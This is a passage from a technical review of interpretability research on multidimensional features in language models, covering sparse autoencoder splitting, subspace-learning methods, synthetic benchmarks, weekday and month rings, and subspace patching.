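Splitting a feature loses its compact description but does not necessarily lose information. If an SAE reconstructs every activation to within $\varepsilon$, the distance between any two reconstructions differs from the true distance by at most $2\varepsilon$. An accurate SAE therefore preserves the shape of the circle, however many atoms it uses. Bhalla and colleagues likewise argue that the issue is how the SAE organises the geometry, not whether the SAE preserves it.

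A researcher can read the position on the circle from the two coefficients of atoms that span the plane, but with 158 lines, the researcher first has to find the lines and put them in order.

Splitting a feature can also require more data. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a bound that implies at least about 1,260 examples of the feature are needed for a 95% chance of seeing each of the 158 atoms used at least once. Without noise, two examples in different directions are enough to determine the plane.

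## Synthetic tests with known subspaces

A trained model must learn both its dictionary and its encoder from activations in which several features overlap, and no theorem guarantees that it will find the right subspaces. Researchers therefore build artificial activations from subspaces they have chosen, train different methods on these activations, and compare the subspaces each method finds with the chosen ones.

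### Selecting blocks by length

Fel and colleagues call their models block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). The encoder computes $p=Wx+c$, as an SAE's does, but then divides the result into $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers each. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\|p_g\|$ and sets the others to zero. If $T$ is the set of surviving blocks, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{g\in T}D_g\,p_g$$

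where the $b$ columns of $D_g$ span the subspace of block $g$. The length of a block measures how strongly its feature is present.

There is no ReLU. In a block with axes $u$ and $v$, Thursday on the weekday circle has coordinates $(-0.90,\,0.43)$, which a ReLU would change to $(0,\,0.43)$. Only points in one quarter of the plane would stay unchanged, and the choice of axes would determine which quarter. A block's length is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes.

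Fel and colleagues built three versions. The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately. In the Grassmannian BSF, the columns of each $D_g$ are perpendicular and have length one, and the encoder is the decoder's transpose times a single learned scale factor. The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed number of active blocks. It shortens every block by a threshold $\theta$,

$$p_g\;\mapsto\;\max\!\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\|p_g\|},\,0\right)p_g$$

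and so removes any block shorter than $\theta$. Its training loss also includes a penalty on the sum of the block lengths. If a block with perpendicular axes of length one represents the weekday circle, that sum is 1 for every day. An ordinary SAE needs seven separate atoms to bring its penalty down to 1, so splitting the circle would save nothing here.

A Bayesian argument supports counting active blocks instead of active coordinates. Take the subspaces as known, and suppose that each block is independently active with probability $q$, in which case its coordinates are uniform over a ball of volume $B$. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Fel and colleagues show that the most probable code minimises

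$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\,B\right)$$

A block is worth activating only if it lowers the squared error by more than $2\lambda$. These assumptions amount to ISA with noise, sparsity and possibly subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. The argument does not determine the size of $\lambda$ precisely, because it compares a probability at zero with a probability density elsewhere, and the result depends on the units used to measure activations. Because the argument assumes the subspaces are given, it also does not show whether the data determine them.

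Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) also selects groups of coordinates by length and has no ReLU. It differs in adding a nuclear-norm penalty on each group's reconstruction map, the matrix that turns an activation into that group's contribution. A researcher sets only the maximum width of a group, and the penalty shrinks the directions that contribute little. In principle, this lets one dictionary hold features with different numbers of dimensions.

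### Adding features or choosing between them

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) also uses low-dimensional subspaces, but it assigns them to different regions of activation space. The method is a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s:

$$x=\mu_c+W_cz+\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the region, $\mu_c$ is its centre, and the columns of $W_c$ are the few directions in which activations vary around that centre. The coordinates $z$ are Gaussian. The approach scales to thousands of regions.

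An MFA assumes that each activation comes from one region. When several regions are plausible, the fitted model averages over them with weights that add up to 1. Under superposition, an activation is a sum of several features. If any four of 128 features can be active together, there are 10,668,000 combinations, and an MFA would need a region for each one for its assumption to hold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result about models that reconstruct activations as weighted averages of learned points. Suppose every activation is the sum of two points, one from each of two unit circles in perpendicular planes. A learned point close to such a sum is at least about 1 away from each circle, because it also contains a contribution from the other circle. The learned points can therefore cover the torus formed by these sums without separating the two circles.

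SMixAE, which Fel and colleagues credit to Francel (2026), adds its units together. It sends the activation through a linear map with an offset and a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. It then divides the result among several "experts" and compresses each expert's share to a few coordinates. SMixAE keeps the experts with the longest coordinate vectors across a whole batch, so the number of active experts can vary between activations.

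### Neighbour distance and independence

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) relies on independence instead of sparsity. Its method, neighbour distance minimization (NDM), learns an orthogonal matrix $R$ and divides the coordinates of $y=Rx$ into groups, each defining one subspace. The subspaces are orthogonal to each other and together span the activation space.

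For every activation $n$ and subspace $s$, NDM finds the nearest other activation, looking only at the coordinates in that subspace. It adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{m\ne n}\bigl\|y_n^{(s)}-y_m^{(s)}\bigr\|$$

Huang and Hahn illustrate the idea in three dimensions. Three features have directions in a horizontal plane, two others lie along the vertical axis, and each activation contains one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three rays, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a plane that combines a horizontal direction with the vertical one, they spread over an area and their neighbours are farther away.

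The connection with ISA runs through entropy. The total correlation between the subspaces is

$$\sum_s H\bigl(y^{(s)}\bigr)-H(y)$$

and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Rotating the data does not change $H(y)$, so making the subspaces as independent as possible means making the sum of their entropies as small as possible. Points with close neighbours have low entropy, and NDM therefore pushes in roughly the same direction as ISA. The match is not exact. The standard nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy uses the average *logarithm* of the distance, multiplied by the dimension of the subspace, whereas NDM adds up the distances themselves. ISA also allows slanted subspaces, because whitening makes them perpendicular first, while NDM looks for subspaces that are perpendicular in the original activation space.

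To find the subspace sizes, NDM starts with many small subspaces and trains $R$. It regularly estimates the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, divides it by their combined dimension, and merges pairs that remain above a threshold. Póczos and colleagues grouped ICA coordinates in a similar way, and both methods miss dependence that appears only among three or more variables. For example, NDM would not merge two coin flips and their product, because any two of the three are independent.

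Huang and Hahn tested NDM on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features form two groups of 20. On each input, a group has a 75% chance of having exactly one active feature, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise has none. Training placed the groups in two perpendicular subspaces of about five dimensions each, although the researchers had not specified how the network should arrange the features. NDM received only the 12-dimensional activations and returned two six-dimensional subspaces, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. It also came close to the true partition with other numbers of features and groups.

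The network's arrangement makes sense because features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference. Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may therefore be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity.

The same data can also support single directions. An SAE with 40 atoms could describe every activation exactly with at most two of them active. NDM keeps mutually exclusive features together, as ISA did with the three dog breeds, while an SAE separates them. The experiment shows that NDM finds the groups when they are the target, but a test that used the same activations and scored methods on recovering the 40 directions could favour the SAE.

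### Sums of known manifolds

Fel and colleagues compared the block methods on a larger problem, with 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half are line segments, and the rest are circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), each spanning two or three dimensions. The factors need about 240 dimensions in total, so their subspaces must overlap. Each activation is the sum of points on four randomly chosen factors, with no noise.

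For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted whether the factor was present, and measured how much of the variance in the factor's true contribution that block alone reproduced. To make the comparison fairer, they allowed the SAE as many atoms as the factor had dimensions. They report results for each method in its best configuration.

| Method | Average share of variance recovered | After repair |
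|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces given | 0.99 | |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE's score measures fragmentation more than lost information. If eight evenly spaced atoms with signed coefficients covered a circle, with only one active at each point, together they would reproduce 98.7% of its variance, but the best two would reproduce only about a quarter. The score is therefore better suited to testing whether a few atoms contain a whole feature than whether the SAE has preserved it.

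The repairs help show which assumptions matter. For SMixAE, Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU and selected a fixed number of experts for each activation. For MFA, they kept the learned subspaces but selected several for each activation and fitted their contributions jointly by least squares, optionally with some further training. MFA had evidently learned much of the right geometry, and its main failure was averaging the subspaces' contributions. Fel and colleagues call the MFA repair a heuristic because it abandons the statistical model behind MFA.

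Bhalla and colleagues had earlier used a similar collection to study SAEs alone. They placed 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight shapes, at random orientations in 128 dimensions and again added four at a time. The SAEs had 512 atoms and kept between 3 and 25 active.

The dimensions of the 48 subspaces add up to 126, which fits inside the activation space, so the data contain no superposition by the definition Bhalla and colleagues use. A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot explain the fragmentation in these SAEs. The data also come very close to satisfying the assumptions of ISA. The subspaces are not perpendicular, but an invertible linear map could make them so, and the manifolds are independent apart from the rule that exactly four are active.

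The SAE captured the manifolds best when about four atoms were active, the same as the number of active manifolds. With fewer, it shared atoms among unrelated manifolds, and with many more, it spread each manifold over redundant atoms. Even four atoms can't reproduce all the active manifolds exactly, because four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average.

Grouping the atoms afterwards largely solved this problem. Bhalla and colleagues grouped atoms with strong Ising couplings, without using labels, and the groups reproduced the shapes of all eight kinds of manifold. The groups were clearest with roughly 8 to 16 active atoms, which is more than when capture peaked. Engels and colleagues also found that clustering SAE atoms worked on toy data containing multidimensional features. An SAE can therefore lose the boundaries of a unit but keep enough information to recover them, at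 least when the units are as clean as these.

### Features of different dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi ran two kinds of test whose results seem at first to conflict on how badly SAEs split features. In one, they embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise and trained dictionaries with 256 columns. The TopK SAE could keep four atoms active, more than the two or three dimensions of each shape, but its atoms still specialised in separate parts of the shapes. A single SASA group of width four responded to the whole of each shape.

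The splitting theorem for the $\ell_1$ penalty does not cover TopK SAEs, so this is useful evidence that they can also split features they have the capacity to represent compactly. However, an SAE with 256 atoms has far more than it needs to represent a few small shapes.

The other test filled a dictionary much more tightly. Dalili and Mahdavi created 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space and made four active at a time. All models had 4,096 decoder columns. The table gives the number of SAE atoms that account for 90% of the SAE's reconstruction within a feature's subspace, and the number of SASA groups needed to span 90% of that subspace. The percentages show how much of the feature's variance each model explains.

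| | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 64 active atoms | 2.0 (99.5%) | 8.1 (98.1%) | 17.9 (96.6%) | 25.9 (94.6%) | 31.8 (92.6%) |
| SAE, 32 active atoms | 2.0 (99.6%) | 8.0 (98.5%) | 15.0 (96.7%) | 22.7 (94.3%) | 646.8 (47.1%) |
| SASA, four groups of 16 | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.0 (98.9%) | 1.0 (98.4%) | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.2 (95.6%) |
| SASA, four groups of 8 | 1.0 (91.6%) | 1.0 (96.0%) | 1.0 (97.6%) | 2.0 (84.1%) | 2.1 (83.0%) |

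With 64 active atoms, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension, whatever the size of the feature. This fits the compact basis of opposite atoms that Michaud and colleagues probably saw in their small SAEs, and there is no sign of runaway splitting. But if the dimensions are spread evenly, two atoms per axis would take about 4,350 atoms, slightly more than the dictionary has. The SAE therefore had no spare atoms for splitting, unlike in the test with the circle and the helix.

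The 647 atoms for a 16-dimensional feature are probably not the explosion that the covering theorem predicts. If only 16 of the 256 features had 16 dimensions and each had 647 atoms of its own, they would need over 10,000 atoms. Many of the atoms must belong mainly to other features and contribute a little here because the subspaces overlap. The SAE also explained less than half of the variance. Four active features take up about 34 dimensions on average, so a limit of 32 active atoms is already tight. Dalili and Mahdavi gave all features the same average squared length, so a 16-dimensional feature has the smallest coordinates, which are the most likely to fall outside the top 32. The result looks more like a failure to represent the highest-dimensional features than a finely split representation of them.

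SASA's groups match the features well when they are wide enough. When they are too narrow, a 12- or 16-dimensional feature needs two groups, so four groups are no longer enough for four features. With 32 active coordinates, the ordinary SAE explained more variance than SASA for features of 1, 4 and 12 dimensions. Using subspaces as units does not help if researchers have to guess their size and guess too low.

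The nuclear norm penalty is meant to make the guess less important. To test it, Dalili and Mahdavi used 128 features of one to eight dimensions, eight active at a time, and gave SASA 128 groups of width ten. They measured each group's effective rank, the number of singular values needed to account for 90% of the sum of their squares. The penalty reduced the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for groups matched to one-dimensional features, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for groups matched to eight-dimensional features. It also reduced the total variance explained from 98.3% to 97.2%.

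The penalty brings the ranks closer to the true dimensions, but a rank of 4.2 is still a poor estimate of 1. SASA did not recover the dimensions here, even though it had exactly as many groups as features and the correct number of active groups.

### Data made to fit the method

Nearly all of these benchmarks generate data from the model that the winning method assumes. Fel and colleagues derive BSFs from the hypothesis that an activation is a sparse sum of points in low-dimensional subspaces, then test them on data generated that way. Their best Vanilla BSF kept four blocks active, the true number, and each had four coordinates, enough for any factor in the collection. If every activation came from one region instead, MFA would be the matched model, and its low score here would be little guide to its performance on that data. If every feature were a line, there would be no multidimensional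 features for a block method to recover.

The artificial features are also unusually easy to recover. The generators choose them at random, with no topics that make some combinations common, and in the two manifold collections every feature is equally frequent and equally strong on average. None of these manifold tests includes a pair like "in French" and "about Paris", which a method might put in one block just because they occur together.

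The results are still nontrivial, because learning many overlapping subspaces at once with a single-pass encoder could have failed even on perfectly matched data. The tests show that it can work. They are also a fair way to find specific failures in SMixAE, MFA and SAEs. But Fel et al. and Bhalla et al. both describe their generating models as hypotheses, so we can't tell from a high score whether a language model's activations have this structure.

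### Networks trained on known factors

A more informative experiment is to control the training data and let a network learn its own representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) does this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The data come from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and each of the 432 possible combinations of five symbols has its own token. A token's number doesn't indicate which symbols the token stands for.

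To predict the next token, the network has to track what the previous tokens imply about each hidden process. Three of the processes have three hidden states each. A belief about which state such a process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers describe it, and all possible beliefs form a triangle in a plane. The other two processes are more general, but their states also vary in two dimensions.

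A network could represent all five processes jointly, with a probability for each of the $3^5=243$ combinations of states. This would take 242 dimensions, because the probabilities must sum to one. Alternatively, it could give each process its own plane and use only ten dimensions. The smaller representation loses no information if the processes remain independent given the tokens, because each joint probability is then the product of the separate ones.

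The transformers learned a representation very close to the smaller one. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, while the joint representation would have needed 135. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but Shai and colleagues found similar results with 480, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the outcome. Linear regression also recovered the shape of the beliefs about each process from the activations.

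To find the planes, the researchers varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions changed. The five sets of directions had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined. The two totals would be equal if the sets were exactly perpendicular, so a small overlap remained. The overlap was large at the start of training. In the trained network, some of the separation was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, which had about 12 important dimensions.

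In another version, the processes formed a chain, with each one depending on the outputs of those before it. Their states then varied together, but the tokens still contained enough information to track each one separately. The network again represented them in separate subspaces. ISA might merge these subspaces, because the beliefs about the states are statistically dependent. The result is closer to the mechanistic independence of Matthes and colleagues than to statistical independence.

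Shai and colleagues also tested a case where tracking the processes separately makes predictions less accurate. With probability $\epsilon$, they replaced the true token with a random one. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and only genuine tokens carry information about the processes, each about all five at once. Beliefs about the processes therefore become correlated, and five separate planes can no longer hold everything useful for prediction. The networks' representations still fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.2$ they stayed near ten, while at higher values they later expanded.

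Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in tendency of transformers to represent factors separately. Another possible explanation is that tracking the processes separately provides most of the early improvement in prediction, so gradient descent learns to do that first. Under either explanation, training would naturally produce multidimensional units. Older recurrent networks showed the same pattern less consistently. Their activations matched the ten-dimensional prediction at small widths, but the match was less clear in wider networks.

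Unlike language models, these networks have features that are never absent, because all five processes influence every token. The features' ten dimensions also fit easily into 120. The experiment supports perpendicular planes as units when there are few factors and plenty of room, conditions that suit ISA and NDM much better than SAEs or BSFs. It does not test whether a network would preserve such planes if it had to store thousands of them in superposition. Varying the processes one at a time also required knowing them in advance, and the researchers expect that finding similar subspaces without that knowledge will require new tools.

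## Searches for multidimensional features in language models

Nobody knows the factors in an ordinary language model in advance. Researchers can search the activations for any kind of structure, or guess which concepts might need several dimensions and look at how the model represents them. Both approaches only require recording activations.

### Clustering atoms by direction

In 2024, Engels and colleagues used feature splitting to search GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for multidimensional features. If an SAE covers a plane with many atoms, neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, so a clustering algorithm can regroup them.

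For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues took an existing SAE for layer 7 with about 25,000 atoms and grouped the atoms into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between them. For each cluster, they ran text through the SAE and used only that cluster's coefficients to produce a cloud of partial reconstructions, skipping tokens on which all of those coefficients were zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which such a cloud varies most, in order of decreasing variation. They projected each cloud onto four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5), computed the separability and mixture indices in each plane, and averaged each index across the four planes.

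They also looked at plots for about 500 of the clusters. In the three that stood out, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a ring. The ring usually appears in components 2 and 3 because the first component measures how strongly the feature is present. The whole shape is therefore more like a cone, which fits Olah's idea that angle represents meaning and length represents intensity.

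To check the indices against these three clusters, they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. If the score were unrelated to what they had seen in the plots, all three would rank in the top 28 about twice in 100,000 tries. The ranks depend on the formula, though. Another way of combining the indices put weekdays 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

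Mistral's SAE had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering algorithm. Engels and colleagues instead linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of atoms as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave roughly 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of them and again found the weekdays and months, but saw nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible.

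They say they do not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, or most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions. The clustering may also be too weak, or there may be few such features.

*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, observes that most GPT-2 clusters in the study have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, and takes this to mean that most of these features are close to reducible (either separable or mixtures). But the GPT-2 algorithm has to put every atom in one of the 1,000 clusters, about 25 atoms in each on average, so many clusters probably combine atoms for unrelated features. Such a cluster would look reducible even if some of its atoms came from a genuine two-dimensional feature.

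Tokens about the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's ring of days, and "winter" falls between December and January on its ring of months. Engels and colleagues wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the phrases' layer-30 activations onto a plane fitted only to the plain weekdays. The early version moved towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. Olah had proposed this kind of continuity as a sign that a plane holds a single feature. However, seven separate day features could produce something similar if the model activated Monday and Sunday together at half strength. The resulting point would lie at 90% of the ring's radius, which is hard to distinguish from a point on the ring.

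### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues started with nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For each concept, they collected a set of texts that varied mainly in that property. The temperature set, for example, repeats one sentence about the weather with 150 different Fahrenheit values. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at layer 19 for the last token of each text.

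They then trained five types of SAE on ordinary text: standard, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active atoms for a batch of tokens but lets the number vary between tokens, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. Their main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

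Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a few SAE atoms capture a whole concept. They picked the atom that explained the most variance in the concept's activations, then the one that explained the most of what was left, and so on. For a compactly represented ring, the explained variance should level off after two or three atoms. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, it kept rising well past the number of dimensions each concept occupies. They therefore place these SAEs in the dilution regime, although one cannot tell from an average whether every concept follows this pattern.

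They also plotted each atom's coefficient against the value of the concept, much as neuroscientists plot a tuning curve for a brain cell. Most atoms responded to a limited range of values, and the ranges overlapped. In the weekday set, different atoms dominated the regions around different days. In the year set, most SAEs had some atoms that followed the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

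### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If a concept involves dozens of atoms, someone has to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model mentioned earlier. With $s_a=1$ if atom $a$ is active and $s_a=-1$ if it is not, the model gives every on-off pattern a probability:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{a<b}J_{ab}\,s_as_b+\sum_a h_as_a\Bigr)$$

The number $h_a$ adjusts for how often atom $a$ is active in general, and $J_{ab}$ is the coupling between atoms $a$ and $b$. If all the other atoms stay fixed, the four possible states of the pair satisfy

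$$\frac{p(+,+)\;p(-,-)}{p(+,-)\;p(-,+)}=e^{4J_{ab}}$$

A coupling of zero means that, given the state of every other atom, the state of $a$ doesn't help predict the state of $b$. For example, an atom for politicians and an atom for quotation marks may often be active together because both are common in news reports. If a third atom detects news reports, it can account for the connection, and the direct coupling can be zero even though a count of how often the two occur together would still link them.

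In their synthetic tests, Bhalla and colleagues estimated the couplings between atoms by learning to predict each atom's state from the states of all the others. They then grouped atoms with strong positive or negative couplings and checked whether each group's activity had only a few important dimensions.

An Ising model can still make the same mistake as ISA with "in French" and "about Paris". Like other pairwise methods, it can also miss a dependence among three atoms.

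To compare grouping methods, Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant atoms for each of three concepts: colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated the nine atoms into the right groups most clearly. The cosine similarity between atoms and the correlation between their coefficients both failed to recover the groups.

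The search by Engels and colleagues linked SAE atoms by cosine similarity, so it could have missed many features. At the threshold they used for Mistral, evenly spaced atoms on a ring around the origin stay linked only if there are at least six. If the SAE covered the plane with just $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, as the small SAEs of Michaud and colleagues probably did, none of the four would be linked. Atoms that also share a component outside the plane would be easier to find, which may have helped the search find the weekday feature.

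According to Dalili and Mahdavi's summary, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) conjectures that sparsity penalties lead SAEs to cover a manifold with atoms pointing in nearly the same direction, which would favour cosine clustering. The nine atoms in Llama do not fit this conjecture, but nine atoms from one model are little evidence either way. Cosine clustering did find the weekdays in both GPT-2 and Mistral.

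Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a whole BatchTopK SAE without labels, and it recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups of atoms. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still regard regrouping SAE atoms as a workaround, because many atoms respond to several things, which makes the couplings between atoms less clear.

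### The month ring in Mistral and GPT-2

Models that learn groups from the start don't need this extra step. Dalili and Mahdavi compared the Mistral SAE from the 2024 search with their SASA, at layer 8. They selected every SAE atom and SASA group that was active on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month name but on fewer than 1% of background tokens. They found 77 atoms and eight groups.

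Next, they placed the model's activations for months around a ring and noted which unit contributed most in the direction of each position. Twelve SAE atoms each contributed most in some part of the ring, while two SASA groups covered all of it. On month names, those 12 atoms accounted for 28% of the activity of the 77 selected atoms, and the two groups accounted for 67% of the activity of the eight groups. Within the leading group, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

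The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Each SASA group contains eight directions, so the eight selected groups contain 64 in total, not far from the SAE's 77. The SAE also had twice as many directions overall and about 285 active at a time, compared with 80 for SASA, which made it easier for the months to be spread over many directions. SASA does add the grouping, which lets a researcher see the ring by looking at one unit.

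A learned group may still have the wrong boundary. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional group at layer 7 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Engels and colleagues had found separate clusters for weekdays, months and years at the same layer of the same model. A token is rarely both a weekday and a month, so, as with the dog breeds, ISA would tend to keep the two together and the mixture test would split them.

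Some groups have no visible ring or curve at all. Another GPT-2 group covers sports, championships and awards, which form three separate clusters.

### What a ring in a plot can show

In one plot, Dalili and Mahdavi drew the months in the GPT-2 group as a ring. They fitted a projection that moves the months' twelve average positions as close as possible to twelve evenly spaced points in calendar order. Such a plot proves little by itself, because even twelve random positions in six dimensions would explain about 55% of the target ring's variance on average. With eleven or more dimensions, the fit would normally be perfect for any order of the months.

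PCA doesn't use the calendar, so a PCA ring in calendar order is much better evidence than a ring fitted using the calendar. If direction and starting point don't matter, seven days can go around a ring in 360 orders, and twelve months in almost 20 million. So the order in Engels and colleagues' plots is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though they picked the clearest planes from several hundred clusters.

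But an ordered ring can appear even when the feature does not lie in a plane. Suppose a model has seven on-off features with mutually perpendicular directions: "Monday or Tuesday", "Tuesday or Wednesday", and so on around the week. Each day activates two of them. If the days are equally common, the first two principal components place them in order, evenly spaced around a circle, and explain 65% of the variance. Within that plane, both indices have the same values as for a true weekday circle.

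The plot also distorts distances. On the circle, Monday is farther from Thursday than from Wednesday, but in the full space the two distances are equal. According to Dalili and Mahdavi, Modell and colleagues also point out that a low-dimensional projection can hide distortion of a manifold's geometry. Checking how much variation the plot leaves out helps guard against this. On a set of prompts containing terms for times and dates, 14 components were needed to capture 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, though some of that variance came from the surrounding sentences.

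The choice of prompts can also make a representation look simple. If a researcher changes only the temperature in a sentence, most of the variation has to concern temperature, so the first few components will probably show it. *Notes on Geometry Papers* similarly points out that because the 2024 search keeps only the tokens on which a weekday cluster is active, the main variation would naturally separate the weekdays. These plots can show how a model arranges the values of a concept, but not how it separates that concept from everything else in ordinary text.

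Whether a feature is ISA-irreducible also depends on the prompts, because they determine how often each value occurs. Bhalla and colleagues describe the 199 years in their Llama data as a helix. Suppose the model represents the last digit as a position on a ring and the decade as a height on a separate axis. If the prompts include every year of each decade once, the digit and the decade are independent, and ISA would return a plane and a line, even though the plot could easily be mistaken for a helix. The atoms that follow the last digit and those that follow the decade fit this description. If the height instead rose steadily with each year, it would depend on the digit, and the helix would be irreducible.

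A model may also have a ring without using it for the obvious purpose. GPT-2 has rings for weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. It answered 8 of 49 correctly, where random guessing would give about 7. On the equivalent questions about months, it answered 10 of 144 correctly, where guessing would give about 12. They also cite earlier work by Hanna and co-authors, who found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2 and concluded that the model's answers did not depend on it.

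The rings may come from patterns in the training text. Bhalla and colleagues cite Karkada and co-authors (2026), who trace curved representations to symmetries in the statistics of language. Neighbouring months occur in similar contexts, which might be enough for the model to represent them near each other even if it never does arithmetic with them.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B, which can do month arithmetic, has a twelve-month ring where it reads the month but does not use that ring to add. To work out what comes six months after August, the model uses the same features as for ordinary addition, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The same 28 neurons perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Most of the repeating features also need two dimensions, one for a sine and one for a cosine. The result therefore supports multidimensional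 features in general, but casts doubt on the role of the most visible ring in the computation.

### How common these features are

Nobody appears to have published a count of the multidimensional features in a language model. Engels and colleagues recognised three rings among about 500 clusters in GPT-2 (0.6%) and two among about 2,000 in Mistral (0.1%). These percentages are shares of clusters rather than features, and they exclude anything that the clustering missed or that nobody could interpret.

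Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, call manifolds ubiquitous in language models. Their nine concepts support a weaker claim, because they chose concepts that vary continuously or have some other clear structure. They describe five of the nine as lines or as one-dimensional. A one-dimensional manifold can still curve through several dimensions, as the character count does, but these descriptions don't show whether the five do. They also give examples from an unlabelled search, but don't report how many groups they examined or how many had no clear geometry. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows more examples from the same model, also without a total.

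Dalili and Mahdavi offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a chosen concept. They divided 120,000 GPT-2 activations from ordinary web text into 256 clusters and fitted a 16-dimensional subspace to each. Combining up to 16 of these subspaces for each new activation explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single fixed subspace of 256 dimensions. This shows that different activations need different directions, but not that those directions come in groups, because an SAE can also use different directions for each activation.

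They also measured how much the 500 most active groups in one GPT-2 SASA overlap. The median pair had a largest cosine of 0.131, which is consistent with nearly perpendicular subspaces, but about 200 pairs (0.16%) were above 0.5. With coherence that high, the condition for unique recovery holds only when one group is active at a time, and this model used ten.

The known examples are also the easiest for people to recognise. Dates, temperatures, ages and colours have a familiar order, so a researcher who colour-codes the points in a plot can see whether they are in the right place. A three-dimensional feature with no familiar order would look like a shapeless cloud, and inspecting plots or searching for rings would be unlikely to reveal it.

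## Interventions on subspaces in language models

A network can hold information that it never uses, so a clean ring in a plot doesn't show that the ring affects any answer. Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" while researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then answers Paris instead of Rome, later layers used something in that activation to work out the location. A probe could find the landmark in many activations where the same swap would not change the answer.

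Researchers can also replace only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. Let $x$ be the activation on the prompt the model is completing, $x'$ the activation on the other prompt, and $\Pi$ the projection onto the subspace. The patched activation is

$$x+\Pi(x'-x)$$

and everything perpendicular to the subspace stays as it was. Most of the studies below score a patch by its effect on logits, the numbers a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities.

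### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the questions that GPT-2 had failed to answer, such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143. Both models failed when given the same problems as plain modular arithmetic, such as $5+3 \pmod 7$.

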